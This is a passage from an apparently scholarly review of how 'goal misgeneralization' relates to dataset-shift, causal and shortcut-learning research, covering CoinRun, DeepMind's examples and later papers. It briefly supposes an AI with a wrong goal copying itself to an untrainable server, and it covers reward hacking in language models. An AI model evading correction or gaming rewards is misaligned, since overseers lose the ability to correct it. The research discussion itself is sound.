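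These comments do not show what dataset-shift researchers thought. Shah and Evan Hubinger had both guided the project, and Hubinger commented only to note that the post had moved from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. Hilton's research had supplied the network and tools for part of the analysis. The lack of complaints about novelty is also weak evidence, because a statistician who found the result familiar would probably have ignored the post.

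Oregon State University's Alignment Reading Group scheduled a meeting on the preprint and invited anyone interested in the reliability and safety of reinforcement learning. Thomas Dietterich was a professor there, and the CoinRun team later cited his work with Hendrycks on corrupted photographs. But the invitation doesn't show whether he attended or what those present thought of the preprint.

### Objections to DeepMind's examples

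The discussion in October 2022 was more skeptical. In a comment on the DeepMind team's forum post about its paper, Maximilian Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the examples had needed. If the researchers had tried many environments and published only the few that produced the failure, the examples would show that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

Shah, replying from memory and warning that some details might be wrong, said that Monster Gridworld had needed a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran around to avoid the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. At another stage the agent moved almost at random and never learned to plan a path, possibly because apples and shields were so close together that planning helped little.

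Tree Gridworld began as a version of the same game in which the agent never stops learning. The team could not find an algorithm that learned this version and eventually removed the shields. The Gopher example worked immediately.

Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. The team suspected that a language model summarizing news articles might learn that stating real-world facts was important, and then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. As Shah remembered it, the model did sometimes make facts up, but it seemed to be behaving strangely rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

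Shah's answer partly supports the older field's view. When the team put models in unfamiliar situations without careful design, the agents often had not learned the task or behaved erratically. The team had to remove those problems before it saw a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Earlier researchers may therefore have concentrated on breakdowns because that is what they usually saw.

Shah named two examples that had involved no coaxing: the agent that followed an anti-expert, and InstructGPT's advice on robbing a grocery store. The second is doubtful by the team's own account, because the people who rated InstructGPT's answers during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice. The team asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some raters would have scored it highly and others poorly.

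The DeepMind researchers proposed to settle such cases by asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, that would mean the model had learned the wrong goal. They expected such questions to become harder as systems grew more complicated. If InstructGPT is excluded, the anti-expert experiment is the only example Shah discussed that arose unprompted and clearly fits the definition.

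Another commenter concluded that models can stay surprisingly competent while misgeneralizing in odd circumstances, but usually don't. The person replying, apparently Shah, agreed about the systems of the time but not about future ones, which would be more general and more competent, and conceded that the team had struggled to attribute any simple goal to language models in strange situations. So the case for treating the failure as important rested partly on a forecast about future systems, which examples from 2022 could not confirm.

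One commenter in the thread came closest to calling the problem ordinary distribution shift, and saw failures of capability in all the examples. In the first, apparently the anti-expert experiment, the environment suddenly changed and the agent could not learn from the change, "so of course it fails". In Tree Gridworld, the agent kept learning and eventually recovered, which the commenter counted as a success. The commenter found it awkward to speak of language models as having goals and thought the language model example showed faulty pattern-matching.

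Neither Shah nor the other DeepMind researchers replied to this comment in the thread, but the paper and the post already contained parts of an answer. The anti-expert agent steered well and had the information to notice its mistake, so "of course it fails" does not explain why it failed in that particular way. In Tree Gridworld, the recovery depended on trees growing back.

The team had also argued in the post that continual learning makes little difference, because whenever a system acts, that moment can be treated as the test and everything before it as training. A system with the wrong goal might even take an action that stops further learning, such as copying itself to a server where no one can train it. This answers the commenter's point that adaptation would solve the problem, but it also brings the concept closer to dataset shift. That older field had long studied the same situation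 without an agent, where the distribution of the data changes over time.

The commenter was on firmer ground about language models, because the team itself had difficulty finding simple goals in them.

### Whether there is a correct generalization to miss

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, objected to the word "misgeneralization". *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* contrasts two ways an AI that seemed to make people happy in training could turn out badly. The first AI cares about a concept of happiness that differs from its designers' in extreme cases, so once it is powerful, it locks everyone in separate cells and gives them opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It behaved helpfully because of a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, and the balance shifts when the AI becomes more capable.

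Soares thought the word "misgeneralization" was misleading for both, especially the second. Evolution had selected people's ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people invented condoms. On Soares's account, those ancestors had been pursuing other things all along and never had a concept of reproductive fitness to extend wrongly.

Soares also worried that readers who see a single problem of mistaken concepts might expect smarter systems to solve it, since GPT-4 could already explain why drugging people does not make them happy in the intended sense. In Soares's view, the hard part is making a system care about the right concept, which it may already understand well. Shah and colleagues had included a similar point in their definition, which requires the model to be capable of the intended task.

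One reader replied that Soares's first case was a version of the second, since both systems had acquired the wrong goal. The reader thought the cases differed only in whether that goal was coherent or jumbled, and doubted that anyone could say where the boundary was. Wherever it is, a term that suggests one wrong goal is an imperfect fit for agents like those of Dorn and colleagues.

One objection raised in the replies was that the word "misgeneralization" presupposes one correct generalization. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the term by reading both of its parts more plainly. In his reading, "generalization" means that a system trains in some situations and then acts in others. "Mis" expresses the programmer's judgment, as when someone runs a program and finds that it did the wrong thing. The system need not have made a mistake by its own standards.

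A commenter whom Byrnes called Joe accepted that the word could have this meaning but thought it still suggested "some natural correct generalization". Joe proposed "malgeneralization", for an outcome the programmer dislikes, then worried that people would read it as short for "malicious generalization". Byrnes was open to alternatives but not convinced this one was better.

Joe's objection is stronger for some experiments than for others. In CoinRun, the coin earns the reward wherever it is, so running past it is wrong by a standard set before the test. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, calling the agent's choice a misgeneralization relies on an intention that the designers never expressed in training. Geirhos and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2020 by describing a failure to generalize in the intended direction, which makes clear whose standard applies.

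Another reader tried to set an objective standard, defining misgeneralization as whatever falls short of the ideal solution that the training procedure should reach with unlimited data and training time. The same reader saw a problem with this standard, because many training objectives make no sense beyond the data that define them. For example, a model that predicts the next word of human writing has no right answer where no human has written anything.

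The proposal also fails for CoinRun, but for a different reason. Even an agent trained on unlimited standard levels could count as ideal under the proposal and still run past the coin if someone moved it.

One defender of the term "goal misgeneralization" compared the CoinRun agent to a classifier that detects snow instead of huskies, and called the classifier's failure "concept misgeneralization". The comparison answers Soares's objection to the word because it doesn't require an inner goal. But the husky classifier is a standard example of spurious correlation, which suggests that at least this supporter saw the term as extending a familiar idea to agents.

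Lauro Langosco also replied, disagreeing with Soares about the first AI. Langosco argued that an agent rewarded for making people happy is still doing well on the training objective if it does so in a horrible way, so the fault lies in what the designers specified. Langosco quoted the CoinRun team's informal definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to do badly on that objective.

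Langosco then called this definition "flawed in many ways" and gave two examples. An agent's inner goal might concern things outside the game, which a reward function defined only on the game's states cannot express. Extending the reward function beyond the training distribution is also questionable. This second problem affects Langosco's answer to Soares, because saying that the first AI does well on its objective requires deciding what the reward function assigns to people drugged in cells, a situation that never occurred in training. Langosco did not know of a less flawed definition.

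## Which dataset-shift, causality and generalization researchers took up the term

David Krueger, a specialist in distribution shift and first author of the risk extrapolation paper, joined the CoinRun project after its 2021 preprint and provided the formal version of the definition that Langosco later criticized. He and Robert Kirk, who led a long survey of generalization in reinforcement learning, are the clearest cases of researchers from the older field taking up the term "goal misgeneralization". But both contributed to the ICML paper, so their use of the term is weaker evidence of how the field received it than an outsider's would be.

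### Krueger's part in the ICML paper

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues credit Krueger with much of the writing and with proposing the definition based on agents and devices. He also suggested the maze experiment in which the region where the cheese can appear grows step by step. He and Langosco specified the test on the 20 by 20 grid, and Orseau then ran it.

Any researcher on distribution shift might have proposed the maze experiment, which varies the training data and measures performance in unfamiliar mazes. The definition is more surprising, because for it Krueger used a framework for judging whether a system behaves as if it has a goal. He knew risk extrapolation well, but that method relies on average losses, which cannot show whether an agent got lost or went confidently to the wrong corner. He presumably thought that the usual measures of out-of-distribution performance missed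 something.

Even so, he may not have seen the term as a break with his field. In a footnote to the paper, the team explains why it did not just use the term "misaligned mesa-optimization", which could mean the same thing under a broad enough definition. The team wanted a term that would "emphasize the connection to OOD generalization" and not depend on a notion of optimization. It succeeded better at the first aim than the second, since the formal definition still depends on whether a policy seems to be maximizing some reward. The team also called existing research on out-of-distribution generalization largely complementary to its own.

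### Causal confusion as a cause

In 2022, Kirk and Krueger linked goal misgeneralization to causal confusion. They were worried about large models that learn from a fixed dataset and later have to act in the world. A model that is wrong about what causes what may predict poorly in new situations, which they counted as a failure of capabilities. If that mistake concerns the things its goal is about, the model may instead competently pursue changes that do not bring the reward, which they counted as goal misgeneralization. They first wrote "objective misgeneralisation", but switched after a reader pointed out that "goal misgeneralization" was the standard term.

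They illustrated the problem with shorts and ice cream. People wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, but the model sees only the clothes and the purchases. Let S mean that someone is wearing shorts, I that they buy ice cream, and Z whether it is sunny. The model can learn only the average

P(I | S) = Σ_z P(I | S, Z = z) · P(Z = z | S)

For example, suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 90 percent of sunny days and 20 percent of cloudy ones. In a town where 80 percent of the days people wear shorts are sunny, the probability that someone in shorts buys ice cream, P(I | S), is 0.76. In a town where only 30 percent are sunny, the probability is 0.41. This is concept shift, and a model trained on both towns together will predict something in between, which is wrong for both. Data from more towns will not fix this unless the model also learns which town each record came from.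 A model used to sell ice cream by persuading people to wear shorts will do even worse.

CoinRun was an easier case than the ice cream example, because the agent could often see the coin, whereas the ice cream data don't include the real cause.

Kirk and Krueger therefore used the older field's vocabulary for the cause of the failure and the new term for one of its possible effects. This is probably the most natural way to combine the two, and it leaves open whether the failure is new. They also doubted that invariant prediction would solve the problem, although Krueger had helped invent one such method. These methods require labels for the environments the data came from, and Kirk and Krueger thought it unclear whether they work in practice.

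### The survey that left both papers out

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), Kirk's best-known work on the subject, does not mention goal misgeneralization. It reviews research on agents that must perform in new environments without further training. The first version came out about six months after the CoinRun preprint, and a journal published a revised version in 2023. The revised reference list includes several works from 2022, but neither the CoinRun team's work nor the DeepMind paper. By then, Kirk had commented on a draft of the ICML paper, which cites the survey.

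The survey does not classify the CoinRun result, although the result would fit easily into its framework. Kirk and colleagues describe a collection of environments in which a "context", such as the number that generates a level, determines which environment the agent meets. Training and test contexts may come from the same distribution or from different ones. The survey sorts tests by what varies between environments: what the agent observes, the state of the environment, the rules by which that state changes, or the reward. The moved coin would count as a change of state, with test levels drawn from a different distribution.

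Kirk and colleagues also argued for an experimental design much like the CoinRun team's. In Procgen, a single number determines everything about a level, and researchers normally train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range. The survey argues that environments generated entirely this way limit how precisely anyone can study generalization, and it recommends combining random generation with factors that researchers control. The CoinRun team had done this by keeping the random levels and moving only the coin, so the preprint would have been a good example.

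What the survey's framework lacks is a way to distinguish one kind of failure from another. It gives a standard measure from supervised learning, the generalization gap:

GenGap(φ) = E_test[L(φ, x, y)] − E_train[L(φ, x, y)]

Here φ is the model, and L is its loss on an input x with correct output y. Like any single score, the gap can be the same for an agent that runs past the coin and one that gets stuck. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that the measure was imperfect, since a model guessing at random in both settings has a gap of zero. They also objected to reporting a single test score and recommended separate scores for different kinds of test environment. These would show which changes make an agent perform worse, but not whether the agent was lost or pursuing a different goal.

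The survey comes closest to the distinction when it discusses inverse reinforcement learning. It separates the problem of whether a reward function inferred from demonstrations still holds in new environments from the problem of whether the policy trained on it does. If only the inferred reward is wrong, the agent may still be capable, but pursue the wrong thing. As the 2022 papers use the term, however, goal misgeneralization means learning a wrong goal from a correct reward, and here the reward itself is wrong.

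The omission may simply be a matter of scope. Kirk and colleagues set out to catalog benchmarks and training methods, and the CoinRun work offered neither a standard benchmark nor a new method. They also excluded research on several interacting agents, which would have ruled out DeepMind's example of the agent that followed an anti-expert.

### A moved coin as an intervention

Causality researchers study what happens when someone changes one part of a system, so their vocabulary suits the CoinRun experiment well. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to cope with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

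They measured how well an agent copes by its regret:

δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U]

U is the utility the agent should be maximizing, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best possible policy, so δ is the utility the agent loses by not following π*. They represented a shift as an intervention on a variable in the environment, such as fixing its value or reversing it. For almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, the best policies under all such shifts are enough to reconstruct which variables affect which. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

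For example, in a game with two doors, a coin lies behind one of them, and in training a sign always points to it. Someone may have seen the coin and then set the sign, or read the sign and then hidden the coin behind the door it pointed to. The training data look the same either way. But the difference matters if the agent learns that someone will reverse the sign. If the sign depends on the coin, the agent should now choose the other door. If the coin depends on the sign, reversing the sign moves the coin too, so the agent should still follow the sign. An observer can therefore work out the causal direction from how a well-adapted agent responds.

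Richens and Everitt cite the DeepMind paper for an example of a shift, "changing the position of objects", alongside a study of image classifiers tested on shifted pictures. In their notation, moving an object by a distance k is the intervention do(X = x + k). They do not cite the CoinRun team, and the term "goal misgeneralization" appears only in their reference list, in the title of the DeepMind paper.

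Even this citation is weak evidence that the idea had spread, because both researchers could easily have found the DeepMind paper on goal misgeneralization. They worked at Google DeepMind and had previously written a paper with two of its co-authors, Ramana Kumar and Zachary Kenton.

Richens and Everitt's theorems also fit CoinRun less well than the citation might suggest, because they assume that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its utility. That assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, including CoinRun, a platform game where each jump affects what comes next. The researchers expected that they could extend the result to such cases.

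Richens and Everitt also exclude problems where one policy is best under every distribution. An agent that could see a whole CoinRun level would face such a problem, because going to the coin is the best policy wherever the coin is. They call these cases trivial because an agent can generalize without learning anything about how its environment works. The real CoinRun agents saw only part of the level, so their task was somewhat harder. But the example shows that a trained network can still fail on a problem that is trivial in this formal sense, if nothing in training favors the one policy that always works.

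Regret, like the generalization gap, does not distinguish one kind of failure from another. Richens and Everitt define adaptation as the ability to "competently pursue goals (minimize regret)" after a shift. Their main theorem concerns agents that succeed at this, so they did not need to classify the agents that fail.

A second theorem gives the CoinRun team more support. Richens and Everitt showed that an accurate causal model is enough, without further data, to work out the best policy for any utility function that depends on the modeled variables. They used this to suggest how general competence might arise from narrow training. The theorem also implies that understanding an environment does not determine what to do in it. An agent with a perfect causal model of CoinRun could use it to reach the coin or to reach the wall. This is close to the CoinRun team's view that capabilities correspond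 roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function.

Richens and Everitt caution that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. DeepMind's replication of CoinRun gives some idea of how much variety is enough in practice. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could collect it anywhere. Most of the coin's test positions never occurred in training, so importance weighting would have been useless and there was no guarantee that the agents would generalize. But the training levels did separate the coin from the end of the level, and that seems to have been sufficient for these agents.

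### Where the surveys would put it

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) complained in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that researchers had put much more effort into algorithms than into evaluation. They wanted evaluations to measure a model's overall performance and also show which types of shift it can handle and which inputs are safe or risky for it. Like the recommendation by Kirk and colleagues, this proposal is about where a model does badly.

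*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes domain generalization as the problem of learning from several sources of data and performing well on a new one, where all the sources share a fixed set of labels. In that setting, a model has little opportunity to act competently while still getting the answer wrong.

The category of shortcuts fits CoinRun more closely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) builds on the definition by Geirhos and colleagues and ties each shortcut to the spurious correlation behind it. It also corrects an earlier formal definition designed for group robustness, which concerns models that fail on rare groups in the data, such as the few cows photographed on beaches. According to the survey, that definition left out cases where the spurious correlation is perfect. Standard CoinRun is one of these cases, so the corrected taxonomy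 can classify the CoinRun agents as models that learned a shortcut from a perfect spurious correlation.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with agents directly and connects spurious correlations to changes in environment, as the CoinRun result does. A researcher can treat a hidden common cause as part of the context and intervene on it to create new environments. Policies that do well across those environments will tend to depend less on spurious correlations. In CoinRun, the level generator's rule for placing the coin corresponds to the hidden cause, and changing that rule produces the test levels.

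The same survey describes research on generalization as usually "performance-oriented" and concerned with how well a policy does in new environments. Research on spurious correlations, it says, more often starts from an assumed causal graph and tries to remove the resulting bias. This contrast helps explain why the distinction between goals and capabilities could go unnoticed, since researchers can measure how much reward the agent loses, or look for the misleading cue, without checking whether the agent stayed competent.

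### Why a researcher might not cite the papers

The survey by Kirk and colleagues is confirmed to omit both papers. A single survey cannot represent several fields, and Kirk knew the work and used its terminology elsewhere. The survey is still useful for comparing explanations of the omission, because more is on record about what Kirk knew than about what most authors know when they leave a paper out.

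The simplest explanation is that researchers did not know about the CoinRun work. This could explain the survey's first version, because in November 2021 the work was a preprint and a workshop poster, and its title used a phrase from an alignment forum. It cannot explain the journal version. It is also not a convincing explanation for why Richens and Everitt omitted the CoinRun team, because the DeepMind paper they cite credits that team with the original experiment. Researchers who work only on images or tables of data are more likely to have missed the work, although they would be expected to follow ICML.

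Some researchers may instead have recognized the failure as an old one and seen no reason to cite a new paper about it. Richens and Everitt treat the moved coin as an ordinary shift, which fits this explanation but fits equally well if they just needed an example and knew of one. Kirk adopted the distinction between misgeneralized goals and misgeneralized capabilities in his work with Krueger, which counts against this explanation in his case. Neither the survey nor Richens and Everitt's paper disputes the claims of novelty, but this doesn't show agreement, because a researcher who found those claims empty might well have said nothing.

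A focus on supervised learning explains more. The CoinRun team had limited its claim to reinforcement learning, and a survey of image classifiers can reasonably leave out a paper about agents in video games. Kirk and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning had borrowed many of its methods from supervised learning, especially for changes in appearance, and that changes in states, dynamics and rewards had received less study. The moved coin is one of these less-studied changes, a change of state. But the focus on supervised learning does not account for their own survey, or for Richens and Everitt, who discuss decisions and agents throughout.

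A better explanation for why those works do not use the term is how they measure failure. Kirk and colleagues compare scores, and Richens and Everitt bound regret. A researcher using either measure can treat the CoinRun experiment as one more case of a policy that loses reward after a shift, without needing a term for how that happens. If that is the main reason, their omission of the term is little evidence of whether these researchers thought goal misgeneralization was new. It does lend some support to the CoinRun team's complaint that work on generalization had largely failed to separate the two kinds of failure, because the usual measures still did not separate them after the team published its results.

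## How later papers on goal misgeneralization cite the older work

Researchers who studied goal misgeneralization after 2022 varied widely in how much dataset-shift research they cited. Some used its theories to explain their results or borrowed its methods. Others began the history of the problem with the two 2022 papers.

### Color, shape and the random seed

The CoinRun team had found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this experiment in a smaller maze. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

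They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The original agent may therefore have preferred the gem partly because it was visible more often. When they redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, most agents still went for the gem.

They then replaced the red line with a green one and tested 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. Many agents went to the green line and others to the yellow gem. Most still navigated as efficiently as before, so the seed had changed their apparent goal without making them less capable.

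The likely explanation is how computers store color. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to the line, while one that relies on the red grid goes to the gem. An apparent preference for shape or color may therefore reflect which grid the agent happened to use. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, which supports the explanation, but some agents clearly did not fit it.

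Ramanauskas and Şimşek connect this result to the underspecification paper by D'Amour and colleagues. They say their work shows the same effect of random seeds in reinforcement learning, which makes goal misgeneralization an example of a known problem. They also accept DeepMind's view that some image classifier failures count as goal misgeneralization. Their discussion of related work does not mention causal confusion or the general theory of dataset shift.

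Their experiment connects the two literatures. The agents in the small maze, unlike the CoinRun agents, diverged when only the seed changed, and they stayed competent. Underspecification can therefore lead agents to pursue different goals skillfully, as well as to make different amounts of error.

Dorn and colleagues, including Krueger, also attributed goal misgeneralization to underspecification. They proposed that small features of the environment might determine which of several learned goals an agent pursues, much as an explicit instruction would. They called this implicit goal conditioning.

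### Attempts to prevent the failure

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) most plainly classify goal misgeneralization as dataset shift, calling it "a particular form of OOD failure" in reinforcement learning. They cite the 2009 collection on dataset shift, a 2012 paper by Jose Moreno-Torres and colleagues on unifying the field's terms, and surveys of methods for coping with new sources of data. They cite the earlier paper by the CoinRun team but not DeepMind's.

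The team's algorithm, ACE, also draws on an idea from dataset-shift research called diversification, in which researchers train several models that all fit the training data but rely on different features, then choose among them. ACE collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any information about reward. From these it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then pick the correct function by comparing two pictures.

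An agent trained further on the chosen reward reached the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent and 55.50 percent for a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right. The improved agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is also proprietary, which makes it hard for others to find out why it works.

The researchers behind *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* made more use of theory. They considered the share α of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Suppose that the best possible score in each level is at most 1 and the worst is 0. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

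average training loss ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

If training stops once a policy is within δ of the best possible average, a policy with the wrong goal can meet that threshold when α is no larger than δ. This qualifies the lesson from importance weighting, because a training method that is only approximately optimal may ignore a small share of informative levels.

Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels by looking for those with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. If a mouse in a maze ignores the cheese and runs to a corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels.

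With ordinary random training, agents in this maze kept pursuing the corner until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods prevented the failure when 1 percent of levels did. The most advanced one prevented it at every nonzero share the team tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. It did so only when the team supplied the exact best score for each level, and designers can calculate that score for a small maze but rarely for a realistic task. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than random training in a game with keys and chests.

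This team compared goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, citing Geirhos and colleagues, but said that the newer term emphasizes "shortcut *reward functions*" rather than shortcut policies. That is probably the most concise statement of what the newer term adds, but it only helps if an observer can tell which reward function a policy seems to follow. The team also cited the survey by Kirk and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Miguel Suau and colleagues on agents that learn misleading habits. To support the assumption that designers can provide correct rewards in the rare levels that matter, they cited two methods for making classifiers less dependent on spurious correlations. They did not cite the 2009 collection, D'Amour and colleagues, the causal confusion paper or invariant risk minimization, even though Krueger was a coauthor.

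They did correct the history in another way, by crediting Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with distinguishing incapable failures from capable but unwanted ones in a February 2018 blog post. That post predates the two 2019 pieces that Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues thought were perhaps the first to draw the distinction. The correction drew on the alignment community's own writing rather than the literature on dataset shift.

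Two papers from 2024 cite much less of the older work. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo records of an agent's runs through the cheese maze. In 80 percent of queries, it pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then had it compare pairs of runs, trained a reward model on its preferences, and used that model for the last third of the agent's training. They tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese was placed during training. The method improved test scores for seven sizes and matched ordinary training for the other three. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner.

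Nait El Barj and Sautory call the failure a type of robustness failure and refer to the "confoundedness" of the environment, but they cite no research on dataset shift or confounding. Apart from the CoinRun team's work, the only research on generalization in reinforcement learning they cite is the paper that introduced Procgen. They summarize DeepMind's paper accurately in the text as "Shah et al.", but their bibliography entry lists A. Shah, B. Johnson and C. Patel, gives a different title, and cites volume 45 of the *Journal of AI Research* for 2022. The entry is probably a mistake, since the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had reached volume 76 by January 2023.

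In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. They tested several rules for when the agent should ask, based on how uncertain its choice of action was or how unusual the image looked. All of the rules improved the agent's score, but none clearly beat asking at random moments. The rules based on uncertainty mostly made the agent ask at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin.

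To find out why, they trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game images and asked 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present, but never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features, and asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin. If so, the agent lacks something it needs for the intended task, and CoinRun might involve a failure of capability as well as of goals under DeepMind's definition. The CoinRun team's measurements are evidence against this, because its agents missed the coin less often than agents that couldn't see it would have.

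Trinh and colleagues present goal misgeneralization as "one particularly severe risk of distribution shift". They support this by citing a recent survey of robot decision-making under distribution shift and a recent study of how shift affects reinforcement learning. They cite none of the older dataset-shift papers.

### Goals that persist through training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) makes the broadest use of the older literature. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in a maze, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

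The researchers gave every object a score for each agent trained without distracting objects. In about 90 percent of held-out pairs of objects, the scores correctly predicted which one the agent reached more often. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent. The result supports the CoinRun team's view that an agent can pursue something coherent outside its training environment, at least in a simple maze.

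The agent often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as their color, the agent valued the second goal's new shape less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explained this with a simple model in which training on a goal continues until the combined value of its features reaches a target. If the agent already values red, a red object starts closer to the target, so training adds less value to its shape.

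Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which easy features dominate a network's training and prevent it from learning other informative ones. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described the effect in 2021. Brown and Young also cite Geirhos and colleagues on shortcuts and de Haan and colleagues on causal confusion. Of the works the CoinRun team had left out, the causal confusion paper is one of the most relevant to goal misgeneralization.

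They write that research on generalization in reinforcement learning is "mostly focussed on generalisation of agent capabilities, rather than their values". This is a milder version of the CoinRun team's complaint, and it follows citations of the main works it applies to. They use dataset-shift research to explain which features agents learn first, and they call the resulting behavior goal misgeneralization.

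Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and they do not cite D'Amour and colleagues or Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who had shown how much seeds can matter. They argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to using multiple seeds. That is reasonable for patterns across all the agents, but a single agent's preferences might change if they retrained it with another seed.

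*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites more recent causal work, a theorem by Richens and Everitt on agents that cope with many shifts, but notes that the agent's goal is given in the theorem. It defines goal misgeneralization as being robustly capable in new conditions with respect to the wrong goal. Here causal theory helps define what it means for the agent to stay competent, which the older definition of causal confusion did not do.

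### Language models that always choose A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) builds a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. It turns math problems into multiple-choice questions and trains models on versions in which option A is always correct. Every reward is correct, but a model can earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

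They then tested the models on 135 questions with the correct answers in random positions. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B scored 82 percent after training on shuffled answers. After training on the biased questions, it scored only 31 percent and chose A 94 percent of the time. Some larger models kept most of their accuracy. Other models worked out the right number but still chose A, showing the retained competence that the term "goal misgeneralization" requires.

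The measured rate of this behavior depends on the method. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, another language model judged that 66 percent of responses combined correct reasoning with a wrong choice, while a check that looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning found 19 percent. Both rates were far higher than after training on shuffled answers, so the effect is clear, though its size is uncertain.

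Mishra and colleagues call their experiment a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization. They also describe it as shortcut learning from a "confounded" reward that leaves the policy "underspecified", but they do not connect these terms to the research they came from. They discuss related work on language models, including the models' known bias toward certain answer positions and studies of whether the models' written reasoning matches their answers.

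*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), another language-model paper, places shortcut learning on the opposite side of the distinction. The researchers trained a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Further training on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent and lowered accuracy on B questions from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had taught it to respond as Alice.

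In their introduction, Barzdukas and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues for failures of capability and the CoinRun team for capable behavior that developers did not intend. "Failure of capability" describes many shortcuts, but not the stars-and-moons network, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to show that a model can generalize well in an unintended direction. The minimax regret team had treated the Geirhos paper as the work most closely related to goal misgeneralization. Researchers can therefore cite the older work without agreeing on how it relates to the new term.

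### Seven papers compared

The table's "omitted work" column refers to the papers on covariate shift, invariant prediction, domain adaptation theory, causal confusion and observational overfitting that the CoinRun team left out of its 2022 versions.

| Paper | Older work it cites | Cites an omitted work? | How it describes the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023 | Underspecification; choice of shortcuts | No | An example of underspecification |
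| Armstrong and colleagues, 2023 | 2009 collection; surveys of dataset shift and domain adaptation; diversification | No | A form of out-of-distribution failure |
| Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024 | Procgen only | No | A type of robustness failure |
| Trinh and colleagues, 2024 | Two recent works on distribution shift | No | A severe risk of distribution shift |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025 | Shortcut learning; spurious correlations; survey by Kirk and colleagues | No | Similar to shortcut learning, but about reward functions |
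| Brown and Young, 2026 | Shortcut learning; causal confusion; gradient starvation; survey by Kirk and colleagues | Yes, causal confusion | A case of goal-directed behavior outside training |
| Mishra and colleagues, 2026 | None on dataset shift or causality | No | A result of a correct but confounded reward |

Most of the seven papers place goal misgeneralization within a larger category, as both 2022 papers did, and none treats the term as just a synonym for an older one. None repeats the claim that no earlier academic work had focused on the problem, although Nait El Barj and Sautory write that there is relatively little research on it.

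### Shorter histories in broad safety papers

Papers that discuss goal misgeneralization as one of many risks usually need only a definition and an example, and they tend to take both from the 2022 papers. Ngo and colleagues cite only those two papers when they define the term. They also give a practical reason to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failures. Suppose an agent plans using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to evaluate them. Improving the predictive model should reduce capability failures. But if the evaluative model is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more effectively for the wrong outcome.

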